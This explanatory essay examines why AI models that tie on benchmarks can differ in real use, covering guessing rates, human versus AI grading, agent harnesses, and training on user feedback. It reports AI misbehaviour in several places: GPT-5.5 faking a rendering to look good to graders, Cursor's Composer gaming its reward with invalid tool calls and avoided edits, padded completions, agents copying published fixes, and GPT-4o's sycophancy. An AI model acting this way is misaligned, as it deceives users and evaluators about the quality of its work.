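The rate excludes questions the model answered correctly. It is the share of the remaining questions that the model answered wrongly instead of leaving unanswered, so it measures guessing rather than ignorance.

In November 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon scored 60 and Opus 5.5 scored 59 on Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored slightly higher than both. The firm's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra, at maximum effort, guessed on 59 percent of the questions it couldn't answer correctly. The firm's October article *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* put the same rate at 50 percent for Opus 5.5 at maximum effort and 11 percent for Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort.

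Suppose two models each answer 70 out of 100 questions correctly and never give a partial answer. The first model answers 50 percent of the remaining 30 questions wrongly and declines the rest, which makes 15 wrong answers and 15 refusals. The second answers 11 percent of them wrongly, which makes about 3 wrong answers and 27 refusals. Someone who acts on every answer will make about five times as many mistakes with the first model, despite the equal scores.

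The Intelligence Index penalizes guessing only slightly. In the weights Raschka lists, how often a model avoids guessing when it doesn't know the answer counts for 5 percent of the total score. The difference between 50 and 11 percent is therefore worth about two points, which a model can easily make up on other parts of the index.

How often a model guesses can also change a lot while its knowledge changes little. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that the guessing rate fell from 92 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51 percent for GPT-6 Astra, with only a modest rise in correct answers.

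How much this matters depends on the job. A lawyer who looks up every citation loses only a few minutes to a wrong one, but nobody catches the errors if a program sends the answers straight to customers. In some work, a failed attempt does little harm. Artificial Analysis gives the example of coding a new feature, where trying something that might not work can be useful. Two models can therefore be equally useful to one user, while one is much more useful than the other to someone else.

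### Would better benchmarks solve the problem?

One could object that the problem is just crude grading, which could be fixed by grading work the way a customer would. The *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) does almost exactly that. It is a test built from 240 paid freelance projects in fields such as architecture, video, audio, product design and data analysis. Each project comes with the client's brief, the input files and the finished work of a professional. The professionals took a median of 11.5 hours and charged a median of $200.

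The researchers first tried grading with a detailed checklist for each project, but found that work could satisfy the checklist and still fall short of professional standards. So they asked trained evaluators to compare the AI's work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. Three evaluators judged each piece by majority vote.

In October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5 percent of the projects. Agents handed in corrupted files, floor plans that didn't match the client's sketches and, in one case, eight seconds of video instead of eight minutes. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* later reported 15.8 percent for Claude Fable 5, an increase due partly to the testers' switch to stronger harnesses. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3 percent for Claude Fable 5.2. The failures of 2025 were therefore a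 poor guide to how models would perform 13 months later.

The gaps between models on the Remote Labor Index also differ from the gaps on other tests. On FrontierSWE, a coding test, Fable 5.2 scored 69.9 percent and Opus 5.5 scored 62.3. On the Remote Labor Index, Fable 5.2 succeeded almost twice as often as Opus 5.5, which scored 21.3 percent. GPT-6 Astra nearly matched Opus 5.5 on the index with 20.8 percent, a difference of about one project, but trailed it by nine points on the AA-Briefcase checklist. Some disagreement is natural because these tests cover different kinds of work. Still, a tie on the Remote Labor Index is much better evidence that two models are equally useful to a client than a tie on a checklist, and to that extent the objection is right.

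Grading of this kind is expensive, however. At the 11.4 minutes that an evaluation took on average, three evaluators need about 137 hours in total to judge one model on all 240 projects. The Center for AI Safety tried replacing them with an AI judge that opens the files and inspects them. It adjusted the judge until its acceptance rate on earlier models matched the human rate of 3.3 percent, then tried it on two newer models:

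| Model | Accepted by human evaluators | Accepted by the AI judge | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% | about 2.9 times |
| Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% | about 2.3 times |

The AI judge scored the two models within a point of each other, but the human evaluators accepted 20 projects from Opus 4.8 and 15 from GPT-5.5. That difference could be luck, but one of GPT-5.5's submissions shows how an AI judge could favour one model. The client wanted realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 built a malformed 3D model, then used an image generator to produce an attractive picture that didn't come from it. To catch this, a judge has to open the 3D file and look at the shapes. A model whose work often looks good on the surface will gain more from a judge that doesn't check the files than a model whose work doesn't.

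Better coding benchmarks have had other problems. OpenAI had recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a more realistic successor to SWE-bench Verified, but withdrew its recommendation after auditing it. In *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, OpenAI estimated that about 30 percent of the tasks were broken. Some tests rejected correct code because it didn't follow details missing from the instructions, and others accepted incomplete fixes. FrontierCode 2.0, a newer private benchmark, directly addresses METR's complaint by grading code on whether a maintainer would merge it.

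Even the Remote Labor Index leaves out projects that require talking to the client or working in a team. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, expect progress on the index to accompany real usefulness, but they stress that its tasks are well defined and largely self-contained. A model that is bad at interpreting vague requests loses few points when every brief is complete.

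Some users report this weakness in GPT-6.2 Astra, which ranks second on the Intelligence Index. *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes mostly negative reactions to a model that solves extremely hard problems but struggles to understand what the user wants. Mowshowitz adds that it seems very good at producing output that AI graders rate highly. His evidence is the impressions of people who chose to comment, so it can't show how far the model's real-world performance falls short of its benchmark scores. But OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, conceded at the launch that the company had more work to do to make its models "nice to work with".

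## How much the tools and software around a model add

Researchers disagree about how much the harness affects a model's results. In some studies, changing the harness moved a model's score by more than 30 points. In others, it made about as much difference as running the same test again. Both findings can be true because a harness involves many separate decisions, which may work well for one model or job and badly for another.

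### One agent run, step by step

When an agent has to fix a bug in a large program, the harness first assembles the text the model will read: general instructions, tool descriptions, the bug report, and a record of the work so far. If the harness drops an important finding from that record, the model has to rediscover it. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) measured how many tokens of instructions and tool descriptions three coding harnesses send with every step. Anthropic's Claude Code sends about 16,600, the open-source OpenCode about 7,000, and mini-SWE-agent, a deliberately simple open-source harness, about 800.

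When the model outputs a request to open a file, the harness adds the file's contents to the record. If the request is in a format the harness can't parse, the harness doesn't carry it out. Mini-SWE-agent gives the model only a command line, while Claude Code and OpenCode also provide tools for reading and editing files.

When a command returns an error or the model's reply is cut off at the maximum length, the harness can try again, tell the model what happened, or end the attempt. Liu and Han ran the open-weight model Qwen3.8-27B on 447 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, the set of software bugs that METR used in its study of maintainers. Claude Code asked the model to continue in the 52 attempts where replies were cut off. OpenCode doesn't ask the model to continue, so 34 attempts ended at the limit, and 33 of them failed.

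After dozens of steps, the record may outgrow the context window, the most text that the model can take in at once. *Same Model, Different Harness* (Lewis, 2026) compared two versions of a harness on 169 tasks with a small window of 20,480 tokens. The model solved 43 tasks with the version that kept the full conversation, and 72 with the version that shortened old tool outputs as the window filled and intervened when the model repeated itself or stalled. Trimming matters less when the window is larger. Mini-SWE-agent never shortens the whole history, and Qwen3.8-27B overran its window of about 131,000 tokens on 11 of the 45 hardest tasks. But Liu and Han found that the model also failed most of those tasks in the other two harnesses.

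A harness may run tests or ask the model to review its work before accepting it. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* describes how a harness without such checks sometimes accepted a patch that fixed the reported bug but broke something else. That harness also let the model treat a test command that had run no tests as useful evidence. A harness with more checks flagged these mistakes in time for the model to correct them.

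Finally, the run ends when the model marks the job finished or the harness reaches a limit on steps or time. Liu and Han allowed 300 steps, while *Stop Comparing* allowed 50. The grader tests whatever code exists at that point, so a repair that takes a model 60 steps could pass under the 300-step limit but fail under the 50-step limit.

A harness can make so many of these decisions that the model hardly affects the score. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (Zhang, Motaali and colleagues, 2026) examined a test in which agents collect trade records from an unreliable data service. The harness retried failed requests, fetched every page, removed duplicates and submitted the results. Kimi and Claude both scored 97.5, but a simple script with no language model scored 96.8. The grading also gave invented records the same score as correct ones. When the researchers left the decisions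 to the models and compared the submitted records with the true ones, Claude Fable 5 scored 0.974 out of 1, while two older open-weight models scored zero. Neither change alone properly measured the differences between models.

### Evidence that the harness matters most

*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* argues that when leading models of similar ability do long tasks, the harness often affects results more than the model does. A far better model would still win in almost any harness. On SWE-Bench Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45.9 percent of the tasks in a standard harness called SEAL and 55.4 percent in Claude Code. The scores of the six leading models tested in SEAL differed by at most 4.9 points, about half of the 9.5 points that Opus 4.5 gained from the change of harness.

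The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public comparison of agents, shows larger swings. On a 50-task version of SWE-bench Verified, switching from SWE-Agent, a harness for software work, to a general-purpose harness cut Claude Sonnet 4.5's score from 68 to 34 percent and GPT-5's from 46 to 12 percent. OpenAI's o4-mini lost nearly 48 percentage points. Chance is unlikely to explain drops this large. When Liu and Han repeated runs unchanged, typically only about 13 percent of the hardest tasks switched between pass and fail, and some of those switches cancelled out.

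Newer models' scores can also differ greatly between harnesses. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of games whose rules the player has to work out. ARC Prize, the organisation behind it, reports results from two kinds of harness. The standard one is the same for every developer's model and carries forward only the notes the model saves. The "provider adapter" uses the developer's own features, which can preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condense long conversations. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize gives the model's score as 62.7 percent with the standard harness and 99.9 percent with the adapter, which also cost less to run ($19,000 compared with $26,000).

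The newer GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 percent with the standard setup and 100 percent with an adapted one, according to the ARC Prize figures that Mowshowitz quotes. He gives 79 percent for Claude Fable 5.2 on the standard setup, which puts it ahead of GPT-6.2. But ARC Prize's *Results* lists Fable 5.2 at 97.72 percent, just behind GPT-6.2's 100, so the choice of setup changes which model leads.

The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* objected to OpenAI's use of the higher score for GPT-6 Astra. The standard score is fairer for comparing models, but the higher one better reflects what customers can do with GPT-6 Astra if they use the features that produced that score.

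### Separating the model from the harness

To measure the two influences, researchers can run several models in several harnesses and divide up the variance, the average squared distance of the scores from their mean:

total variance = variance between models + variance between harnesses + interaction

The first two parts use each model's average over the harnesses and each harness's average over the models. The interaction is what remains, and it arises because a harness helps some models more than others. Here is an invented example:

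| | Harness 1 | Harness 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 50 | 60 | 55 |
| Model B | 58 | 52 | 55 |
| Average | 54 | 56 | 55 |

The four scores are 5, 5, 3 and 3 points from the overall mean of 55, so the total variance is (25 + 25 + 9 + 9) / 4 = 17. Both models average 55, so the variance between models is 0. The harness averages are each 1 point from 55, so the variance between harnesses is 1, and the remaining 16 comes from the interaction between model and harness.

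On average, the models tie and the harnesses barely differ, but scores depend heavily on which model is paired with which harness. A tester who uses only harness 1 will conclude that model B is 8 points better, while one who uses only harness 2 will conclude that model A is 8 points better. A user who can choose the better harness for each model gets 60 from A and 58 from B, a difference of only 2 points.

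*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* reports an experiment that ran GPT-5.4, Kimi K2.6 and GLM-5.1 twice on 100 SWE-bench Verified tasks in each of three harnesses. The minimal harness kept the whole history and had no retries or checks. The improved one condensed old steps, retrieved relevant ones and retried failed tool calls. The full harness added self-checks, detected repeated actions and could return to an earlier state.

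| | Minimal | Improved | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5 | 56.5 | 65.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0 | 58.5 | 63.5 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0 | 59.0 | 60.5 |

Changing the harness moved each model's score by 8.5 to 13 points, while changing the model within one harness moved the score by 2.5 to 5. The variance across harnesses, averaged over the models, was 7.8 times the variance across models, averaged over the harnesses. A second run changed no score by more than one point.

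In the experiment, pairs of models also changed order between two harnesses in six of nine possible cases. Three of these reversals depend on a half-point lead, which is one task across two runs of 100, so they are weak evidence that the order really changes.

The ratio of 7.8 depends on which models and harnesses the researchers chose. They picked three models within a point of one another on a public leaderboard, and one harness that lacked most of the usual aids. In any experiment with similar models and very different harnesses, most of the variance will come from the harness. The comparison is still relevant to models that tie on benchmarks, but only if people use the follower in something like the minimal harness and the leader in the full one.

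### Evidence that the harness matters little

Liu and Han compared Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent, three harnesses that people already use. They ran seven models in all three, from small Qwen models to Claude Opus 5.5, and repeated many of the runs unchanged. All seven models attempted the 45 hardest tasks in SWE-bench Verified, and four of them also attempted the 447 other tasks that worked in their setup.

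No harness scored highest with every model. On the hardest tasks, each of the three harnesses scored highest with two of the seven models, and Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent tied on the seventh. On the larger set, in eight of the twelve comparisons between two harnesses running the same model, the 90 percent confidence interval for the difference in score lay entirely within 5 points of zero. Averaged over the four models in that set, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by only 0.2 points, although Claude Code sends about twenty times as much introductory text.

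Swapping the harness changed the outcome of 13 percent of the hardest tasks at the median, the same share as repeating the run without changes. Swapping the model changed 26 percent. A harness that was better at certain tasks should also do better on them when the runs are repeated. In 12 cases, exactly one of two harnesses succeeded at a task in each of the two rounds. The same harness succeeded both times in 5 cases, and the successful harness changed in 7, about what chance would produce.

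There were exceptions. With Qwen3.8-27B, OpenCode trailed the other two harnesses by 8 to 9 points on the larger set, apparently because of the replies that broke off. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, it led mini-SWE-agent by 14 points on the hardest tasks but by less than 2 on the larger set. The best harness for one model may therefore be a poor choice for another, and its advantage may disappear when the same model is given other tasks.

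Costs sometimes differed more between harnesses than success rates did. With GLM-5.3-Flash, each solved task cost about three times as much in Claude Code as in OpenCode, with no detectable gain in the number solved. With Opus 5.5, the most expensive harness cost only 8 percent more per attempt than the cheapest. Two models with equal scores could therefore complete different amounts of work on the same budget.

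Scale AI and Reflection AI found a similarly small harness effect with a revised version of SWE-Bench Pro. Dan, Da and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, repaired or removed 480 of the original 731 tasks, which left 642. They then ran three open-weight models in three harnesses:

| | mini-SWE-agent | Pi | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 95.6 | 96.6 | 96.4 |
| Kimi K3 | 97.5 | 96.0 | 97.7 |
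| Inkling | 89.9 | 84.1 | 91.6 |

The harness accounts for an estimated 0.3 percent of the variance in whether an individual attempt passes or fails, and the model accounts for 2.7 percent. Both shares are small because single attempts vary so much for other reasons. Differences between tasks account for 32 percent of the variance, and the remaining 65 percent, which includes luck, is not explained by the task, the model or the harness. Changing the harness can still make a noticeable difference to a model's overall score. Inkling, for example, gained 7.5 points by moving from Pi to OpenCode.

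Dividing up the variance of the nine scores in each study, as in the invented example, makes the disagreement easier to see:

| | Between models | Between harnesses | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* | 0.6 | 16.7 | 1.8 |
| Dan and colleagues | 14.7 | 1.6 | 2.1 |

The total is about 19 in one study and 18 in the other, but the sizes of the two main parts are nearly reversed. Dan and colleagues used three working harnesses and included Inkling, which was clearly weaker than the other two models. Without Inkling, all their scores lie between 95.6 and 97.7 percent, so neither the model nor the harness could make much difference. Their study is good evidence that ordinary harnesses are interchangeable for coding tasks that a model can nearly always solve, but weaker evidence about harder tasks.

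### Why the studies disagree

Some large differences come from badly connected software. *Doc2Harness* (2026) cites a comparison in which the choice of harness shifted coding scores by 27.4 points and the choice of model shifted them by 29.4. But Liu and Han point out that one harness in that comparison scored 19.1 percent with a minimal adapter, the code that links it to the benchmark, and 73.4 percent with a full one. Users can make the same mistake when they install a model and get worse results, but a better adapter fixes the problem.

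Other differences may be random variation between runs. Liu and Han cite a study in which ten runs of one unchanged setup on SWE-bench Verified differed by up to 6 points, yet most harness comparisons rely on a single run. In their own first run of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the larger set, the three harnesses scored within 0.2 points of one another. In the second, mini-SWE-agent scored 3.4 points below OpenCode, which would have been statistically significant on its own. Over both runs, the gap was 1.8 points and no longer significant.

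Noise can also hide a real effect. With 45 tasks, Liu and Han's method would detect a true 13-point difference only about half the time. Their conclusion that harnesses matter little therefore rests mainly on the larger set, where a single run can usually detect a difference of about 5 points.

The harnesses also differ more in some studies than in others. Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent were all built for coding and repeat the same basic cycle of acting and reading the result. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard's 34-point drops, by contrast, came from replacing a coding harness with a general one. Those drops matter more to a company that puts a model into a general office assistant and expects its coding score to carry over than to a programmer choosing between two popular coding tools.

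Harnesses also differ in whether they give models internet access. In Liu and Han's early runs, agents could go online, and DeepSeek and Qwen models looked up the published fix in 312 of 439 attempts. They passed 96 percent of the scored attempts in which they looked it up and 71 percent of those in which they never used the network. Claude models looked up the fix in only 4 of 445 attempts. Web access could therefore make two models tie when one copies answers that the other works out itself. Liu and Han discarded the early runs and blocked internet access.

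The effect also depends on the type of task. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) estimated how similarly two harnesses would rank the same models, with 1 meaning perfect agreement. The estimate was 0.85 for a test of reproducing research results but only 0.15 for a test of using websites, although the second figure is very uncertain. *SciWorkBench* (2026), which tests scientific work, also found that the effect of the harness varied with the model and the field. GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex harness did best in biology, while two different models in Claude Code led in chemistry and physics.

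A larger benchmark doesn't solve this problem. Even with unlimited tasks, the reliability of a ranking of models is at most

reliability = V<sub>model</sub> / (V<sub>model</sub> + V<sub>interaction</sub> / n)

where V<sub>model</sub> is the variance between models, V<sub>interaction</sub> is the interaction between model and harness, and n is the number of harnesses tested. If the two variances are equal, testing in one harness gives a reliability of at most 0.5, and testing in four gives at most 0.8. Hardy and colleagues estimated that, with the harnesses in their data, unlimited extra tasks would raise reliability by no more than 0.10.

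They also found that the same benchmarks ranked particular pairs of model and harness very reliably (0.94 to 0.99), but ranked the models themselves less reliably (0.15 to 0.84). A tie in CAISI's standard harness is therefore good evidence that the two models perform similarly in that harness, but weaker evidence that they would in another.

On longer work, the harness may affect consistency more than peak performance. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 Code on AI research tasks in Claude Code, in each developer's own harness, and in OpenCode. The models ranked in the same order in every harness. Each model's best result from three runs varied by at most 0.035 between harnesses, but Kimi's average was 0.055 higher in its own harness than in Claude Code. A less suitable harness would therefore give a less dependable result to someone who runs the job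 once, though someone who can run it several times and recognise the best result would hardly notice the difference.

### Do stronger models need less help?

If better models can work well with any harness, differences between harnesses will stop mattering. In 2023, Davidson, Denain and colleagues reviewed ways of improving a trained model, including better prompts, tools and early harnesses. They estimated that most of these improved benchmark results more than a fivefold increase in training compute would. Those estimates were for the models of that time, and developers have since trained many of the same skills into models. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* describes this for planning, tool use and error recovery.

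Some newer evidence suggests that strong models now depend less on the details of a harness. Liu and Han separately tested Claude Code without its file-editing tools, without its command line, and in a version from a year earlier. Each change left Claude Opus 5 within one task of its normal result on the 45 hardest tasks. On the larger set, Opus 5.5 scored 93 to 95 percent in all three harnesses, while the weaker Qwen3.8-27B ranged from 70 to 79. But Opus 5.5 solved nearly every task, so its scores can't show large differences between harnesses.

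*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* argues that better models won't make the harness unimportant. Even a very capable model can't correct an error that the harness never shows it. The paper adds that Anthropic has redesigned parts of Claude Code as its models improved, rather than simply removing them. Results from GPT-6.2 Astra also support this argument. It is among the strongest public models, yet it gained about 30 points on ARC-AGI-3 from an adapted setup. A strong model may not need a special editing tool, but it still benefits from access to its earlier reasoning when a task depends on what it learned earlier.

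### Models trained for one harness

A model can depend on one harness because its developer trained it on examples recorded there. Thangarajah, Chen and Hassan (2026), in *DCAS*, tested four open-weight models of about 30 billion parameters that had received extra training for coding, together with the models they started from. These are the SWE-bench Verified scores for two of them, both trained on examples from OpenHands, a popular open-source harness:

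| | OpenHands | Claude Code | OpenCode | mini-SWE-agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, before extra training | 29.0 | 23.2 | 18.4 | 8.0 |
| SWE-Lego, trained from it | 52.6 | 44.2 | 8.4 | 37.6 |
| Qwen3-30B, before extra training | 25.2 | 26.8 | 27.6 | 14.0 |
| Nebius, trained from it | 49.7 | 46.0 | 35.8 | 20.4 |

The Nebius model scored 29 points lower in mini-SWE-agent than in OpenHands. SWE-Lego fell from 52.6 to 8.4 percent in OpenCode because it wrote its tool requests in a format OpenCode couldn't read. Thangarajah and colleagues attribute the differences to the models' extra training, because scores varied by fewer points before it.

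Qwen3-32B lost 72 percent of its OpenHands score when it moved to mini-SWE-agent, and the Nebius model lost 59 percent, so some harnesses are hard for small models whatever their training. Some of the benefit of the extra training carried over to other harnesses, where the trained models beat the originals in five of the six comparisons. The exception was the comparison affected by the format error. But a buyer who tests such a model only in OpenHands will still overestimate how well it works elsewhere.

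Training in several harnesses didn't fully solve the problem. Nex-N1, another of the four models, learned from examples in many formats. It did as well in Claude Code as in OpenHands but lost about half its score in OpenCode. Thangarajah and colleagues think much of the difficulty lies in planning, because harnesses divide up and order the work differently. They trained a model on 576 successful repairs recorded in Claude Code, each with an explicit plan, and it improved in harnesses it hadn't seen in training.

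The larger open-weight models that rival closed ones seem to depend less on a particular harness. GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 varied by less than 2 points across the three harnesses that Dan and colleagues tried, although both scored close to perfect. Liu and Han also ran DeepSeek-V4-Flash in DeepSeek's own harness, where it solved 21 of the 45 hardest tasks, compared with 19 to 23 in the other three. DeepSeek's harness therefore gave the model no visible advantage.

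### Reaching an open-weight model

A harness sends requests to a model through a service interface, or API. The companies behind closed models have added many functions to theirs, such as web search, file storage and a safe place to run code. In *Open Models are ready for agents. Their APIs are not*, published by Mozilla.ai, a developer of agents describes what happened after a switch to an open model. Ordinary chat worked immediately, but tool requests arrived in a slightly different format, there was nowhere to store uploaded files, and without web search the agent answered confidently from outdated training data. The application's team had to build the missing functions itself.

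The developer's team makes software to fill these gaps and gives no measurements, so the article can't show how much performance an average user loses. The loss may be small for coding, because the files and tools are usually on the user's own computer. Claude Code reaches other companies' models through a translation layer, but in Liu and Han's larger test it came within 5 points of mini-SWE-agent with both Qwen models, which ran on local servers. Developers have much more to replace if their product relies on the model's supplier for search and file storage.

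A poor interface can also lower a closed model's score. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8 percent on ARC-AGI-3 in the official harness, which discarded its reasoning after each action. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, OpenAI got a better result by using its newer API to keep that reasoning and summarise older text. People who run an open-weight model themselves can do the same, because they have its full reasoning text and can decide what to keep.

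### How quickly open harnesses copy closed ones

Available comparisons suggest that open harnesses have largely caught up with closed ones for coding. In most of Liu and Han's tests, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent, which has only about 100 lines of code, roughly matched the closed Claude Code. With Opus 5.5, which runs in Claude Code without a translation layer, Claude Code led the open harnesses by about 2 points on the larger set and had no lead on the hardest tasks. Nobody seems to have measured how long a new feature in a closed harness takes to appear in an open one.

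An open harness may not need to copy every update. Liu and Han cite a study of 35 consecutive releases of one harness, which brought no significant improvement with a fixed model and nearly doubled token use. They also found that a year-old version of Claude Code worked about as well as the current one. On this evidence, a team using an older harness with a newly released open-weight model should lose little on coding tasks.

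Ideas also spread between harnesses outside ordinary coding. An open-source entry from Tufa Labs won first place in an ARC-AGI-3 competition that ran until 30 June (ARC Prize, 2026). It used a small open model that played the games by writing and running Python, an approach similar to an existing system called the Duke harness. AI may also make copying faster, and *Doc2Harness* now tests how well models can build a coding harness themselves.

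Leading developers still have an advantage because they can prepare the model and its harness together. OpenAI updated Codex when it launched GPT-6 Astra, and reported that the new combination completed web tasks 1.9 times as fast as the previous one. But outside companies can move quickly if they get early access. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* quotes the makers of Devin, a competing coding agent, as saying they were adding the model to their own harness on launch day. Others can reproduce how a harness works if its code is public, but the code doesn't include the records of users' failed jobs, which its maker can use to decide what to fix next.

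## What developers learn from users and usage records

Companies that serve a model to many people can improve it in a cycle. The product records whether users accept, edit or reject each output, ask again, or give up. Engineers use those records to create training rewards, write new tests or change the harness. They then run an A/B test, which gives the new version to a small, randomly chosen group of users while everyone else keeps the old one. If the results are good, they release the new version, and its users produce the next batch of records.

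A follower whose model ties with the leader's on benchmarks could still do worse in real-world use if this cycle of learning from users improves models a lot and the follower can't run it or find a substitute.

### Learning when to show nothing

Cursor makes a code editor with AI built in. Its Tab model predicts a programmer's next change as she types and suggests it, and she accepts the suggestion by pressing Tab. The model handles more than 400 million requests a day. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, explains how the company trains the model with reinforcement learning, a method that gives each output a numerical reward and makes high-reward outputs more likely.

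Suppose Cursor wants Tab to show a suggestion only if the chance that the user will accept it is at least 25 percent. It can set a reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If p is the chance of acceptance, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The expected reward is positive only when p is above 0.25, so training pushes the model to show nothing when its suggestion would probably fail. Cursor's actual reward also depends on the suggestion's size and on possible jumps to other places in the code.

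The method needs records from the current version of the model, so after each update Cursor releases the new version to users and collects new records. This takes 1.5 to 2 hours per round.

The resulting model made 21 percent fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28 percent higher rate. Since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01, users accepted about as many suggestions as before, but with fewer interruptions. If they had previously accepted 30 suggestions out of 100, they would now accept about 30 out of 79 and reject 49 instead of 70.

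GitHub, the code-hosting company owned by Microsoft, reports a similar pattern for a feature of its Copilot assistant that suggests a programmer's next edit. The table compares each of three successive updates with the version it replaced. The last column is the product of the changes in the first two.

| Update | Suggestions shown | Acceptance rate | Rate of hiding suggestions | Suggestions accepted |
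|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | +17.9% | +10.0% | −17.5% | about +30% |
| Second | −18.8% | +23.2% | −20.0% | about 0% |
| Third | −24.5% | +26.5% | −25.6% | about −4.5% |

GitHub made the second update after developers complained of too many suggestions. Before the third, it tested nearly thirty candidate models, and none was good enough to replace the one in use. The third update also shortened the prompts and the responses, so the table doesn't show how much the users' records contributed. Still, a company needs users to make this kind of improvement, because a benchmark that requires an edit on every task can't measure whether a programmer would have preferred no suggestion.

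### Longer jobs

Cursor's Composer model reads files, runs commands and edits code. Developers usually train such models in simulated coding projects. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues argue in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that simulating the computer is much easier than simulating the person who directs the work. Cursor therefore also trains Composer on the responses of real users.

Cursor starts each cycle with billions of tokens from users' exchanges with the current version. It converts the responses into rewards, updates the model, and runs its standard tests to check that nothing has become much worse. It can release a new version about five hours after the cycle begins. OpenAI, by comparison, made five major updates to GPT-4o in roughly the model's first year in ChatGPT.

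In an A/B test of Composer 1.5, the share of edits that stayed in users' code rose by 2.28 percent, and follow-up messages expressing dissatisfaction fell by 3.13 percent. These gains are small, though repeated gains of this size could add up. Response times also fell by 10.3 percent, which may have pleased users regardless of code quality.

A reward based on users' behaviour can also train the model to do the wrong thing. Cursor at first discarded records in which Composer had sent an invalid request to a tool, so those tasks earned no reward, while other failed tasks earned a negative one. Composer learned to send invalid requests on tasks it was likely to fail, until Cursor began counting those requests as failures. Later, Composer began asking clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it wasn't penalised for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed it was making fewer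 edits and changed the reward again.

According to GitHub's *The road to better completions*, maximising the acceptance rate could favour large numbers of short, easy suggestions. The company now also counts how many of the accepted characters remain in the code. Even then, an early version trained with reinforcement learning wrote long completions padded with comments, so GitHub added a penalty for unnecessary comments.

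Cursor and GitHub could correct these errors because they could see what happened after a user received or accepted an output. A company that only buys a file of accepted and rejected answers would have more trouble detecting them.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Users can also approve of a change that is bad for them. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reported that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

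OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces the model's sycophancy to several changes that had each looked beneficial, including fresher data, a change in how the model used its memory of a user, and a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that together these changes weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

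An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose a frank answer scores 0.8 on the main reward and a flattering one scores 0.6, so training favours the frank answer. On the reward from users' ratings, the frank answer scores 0.5 and the flattering one 0.9. If OpenAI adds the two rewards together, the frank answer gets 1.3 and the flattering one 1.5, so training now favours the flattering answer even though the main reward hasn't changed.

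OpenAI's automatic tests generally looked good, and the small group of users in the A/B test seemed to like the update. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but the launch process had no specific test for sycophancy, and OpenAI went ahead because of the users' positive response. The A/B test was poorly suited to catching sycophancy because its measures, like the new reward, depended partly on ratings from the people the model was flattering.

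The update reached all users by Friday 25 April. By Sunday, OpenAI could see from early use and internal signals that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The company then began adding sycophancy tests to its launch process. It also decided that behaviour problems could block a launch even when A/B results looked good, gave more weight to hands-on testing, and planned a trial phase for volunteers.

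Within two days, wide use exposed a fault that the small trial had missed. OpenAI could also undo the update for everyone because it ran the model itself. The developer of an open-weight model can publish a corrected version, but it can't recall copies people have already downloaded.

### Who holds the records

A developer can run this cycle only if it has the records, which depends on where people use its model. Individuals who use ChatGPT or Codex are using both OpenAI's model and its harness. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* states that the company may train on these users' content unless they opt out. A user who rates an answer sends OpenAI the whole conversation, even after opting out.

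When someone uses a closed model inside another company's editor, the model's developer answers the requests, but the user accepts or rejects the code in the editor. *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* (2026) announced that from 24 April GitHub would train on data from Copilot's individual users unless they opted out. The data include the outputs users accept or modify, the surrounding code and their ratings. GitHub may share the data with Microsoft but not with outside model providers. An outside developer whose model runs in Copilot may therefore never learn whether the user kept the code.

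GitHub's new policy excludes its Business and Enterprise plans, so its training data lacks much of the evidence about professional work. Companies can keep records of that work themselves, as Databricks does through its own gateway.

The table sets out who can usually see what. Contracts and privacy settings may narrow it further.

| Arrangement | Model developer | Harness maker | Hosting company | Customer |
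|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own app | requests, answers, ratings | same company | usually same company | own conversations and later results |
| Closed model in another company's editor | requests and answers | requests, answers, edits, acceptances | requests and answers | own work and later results |
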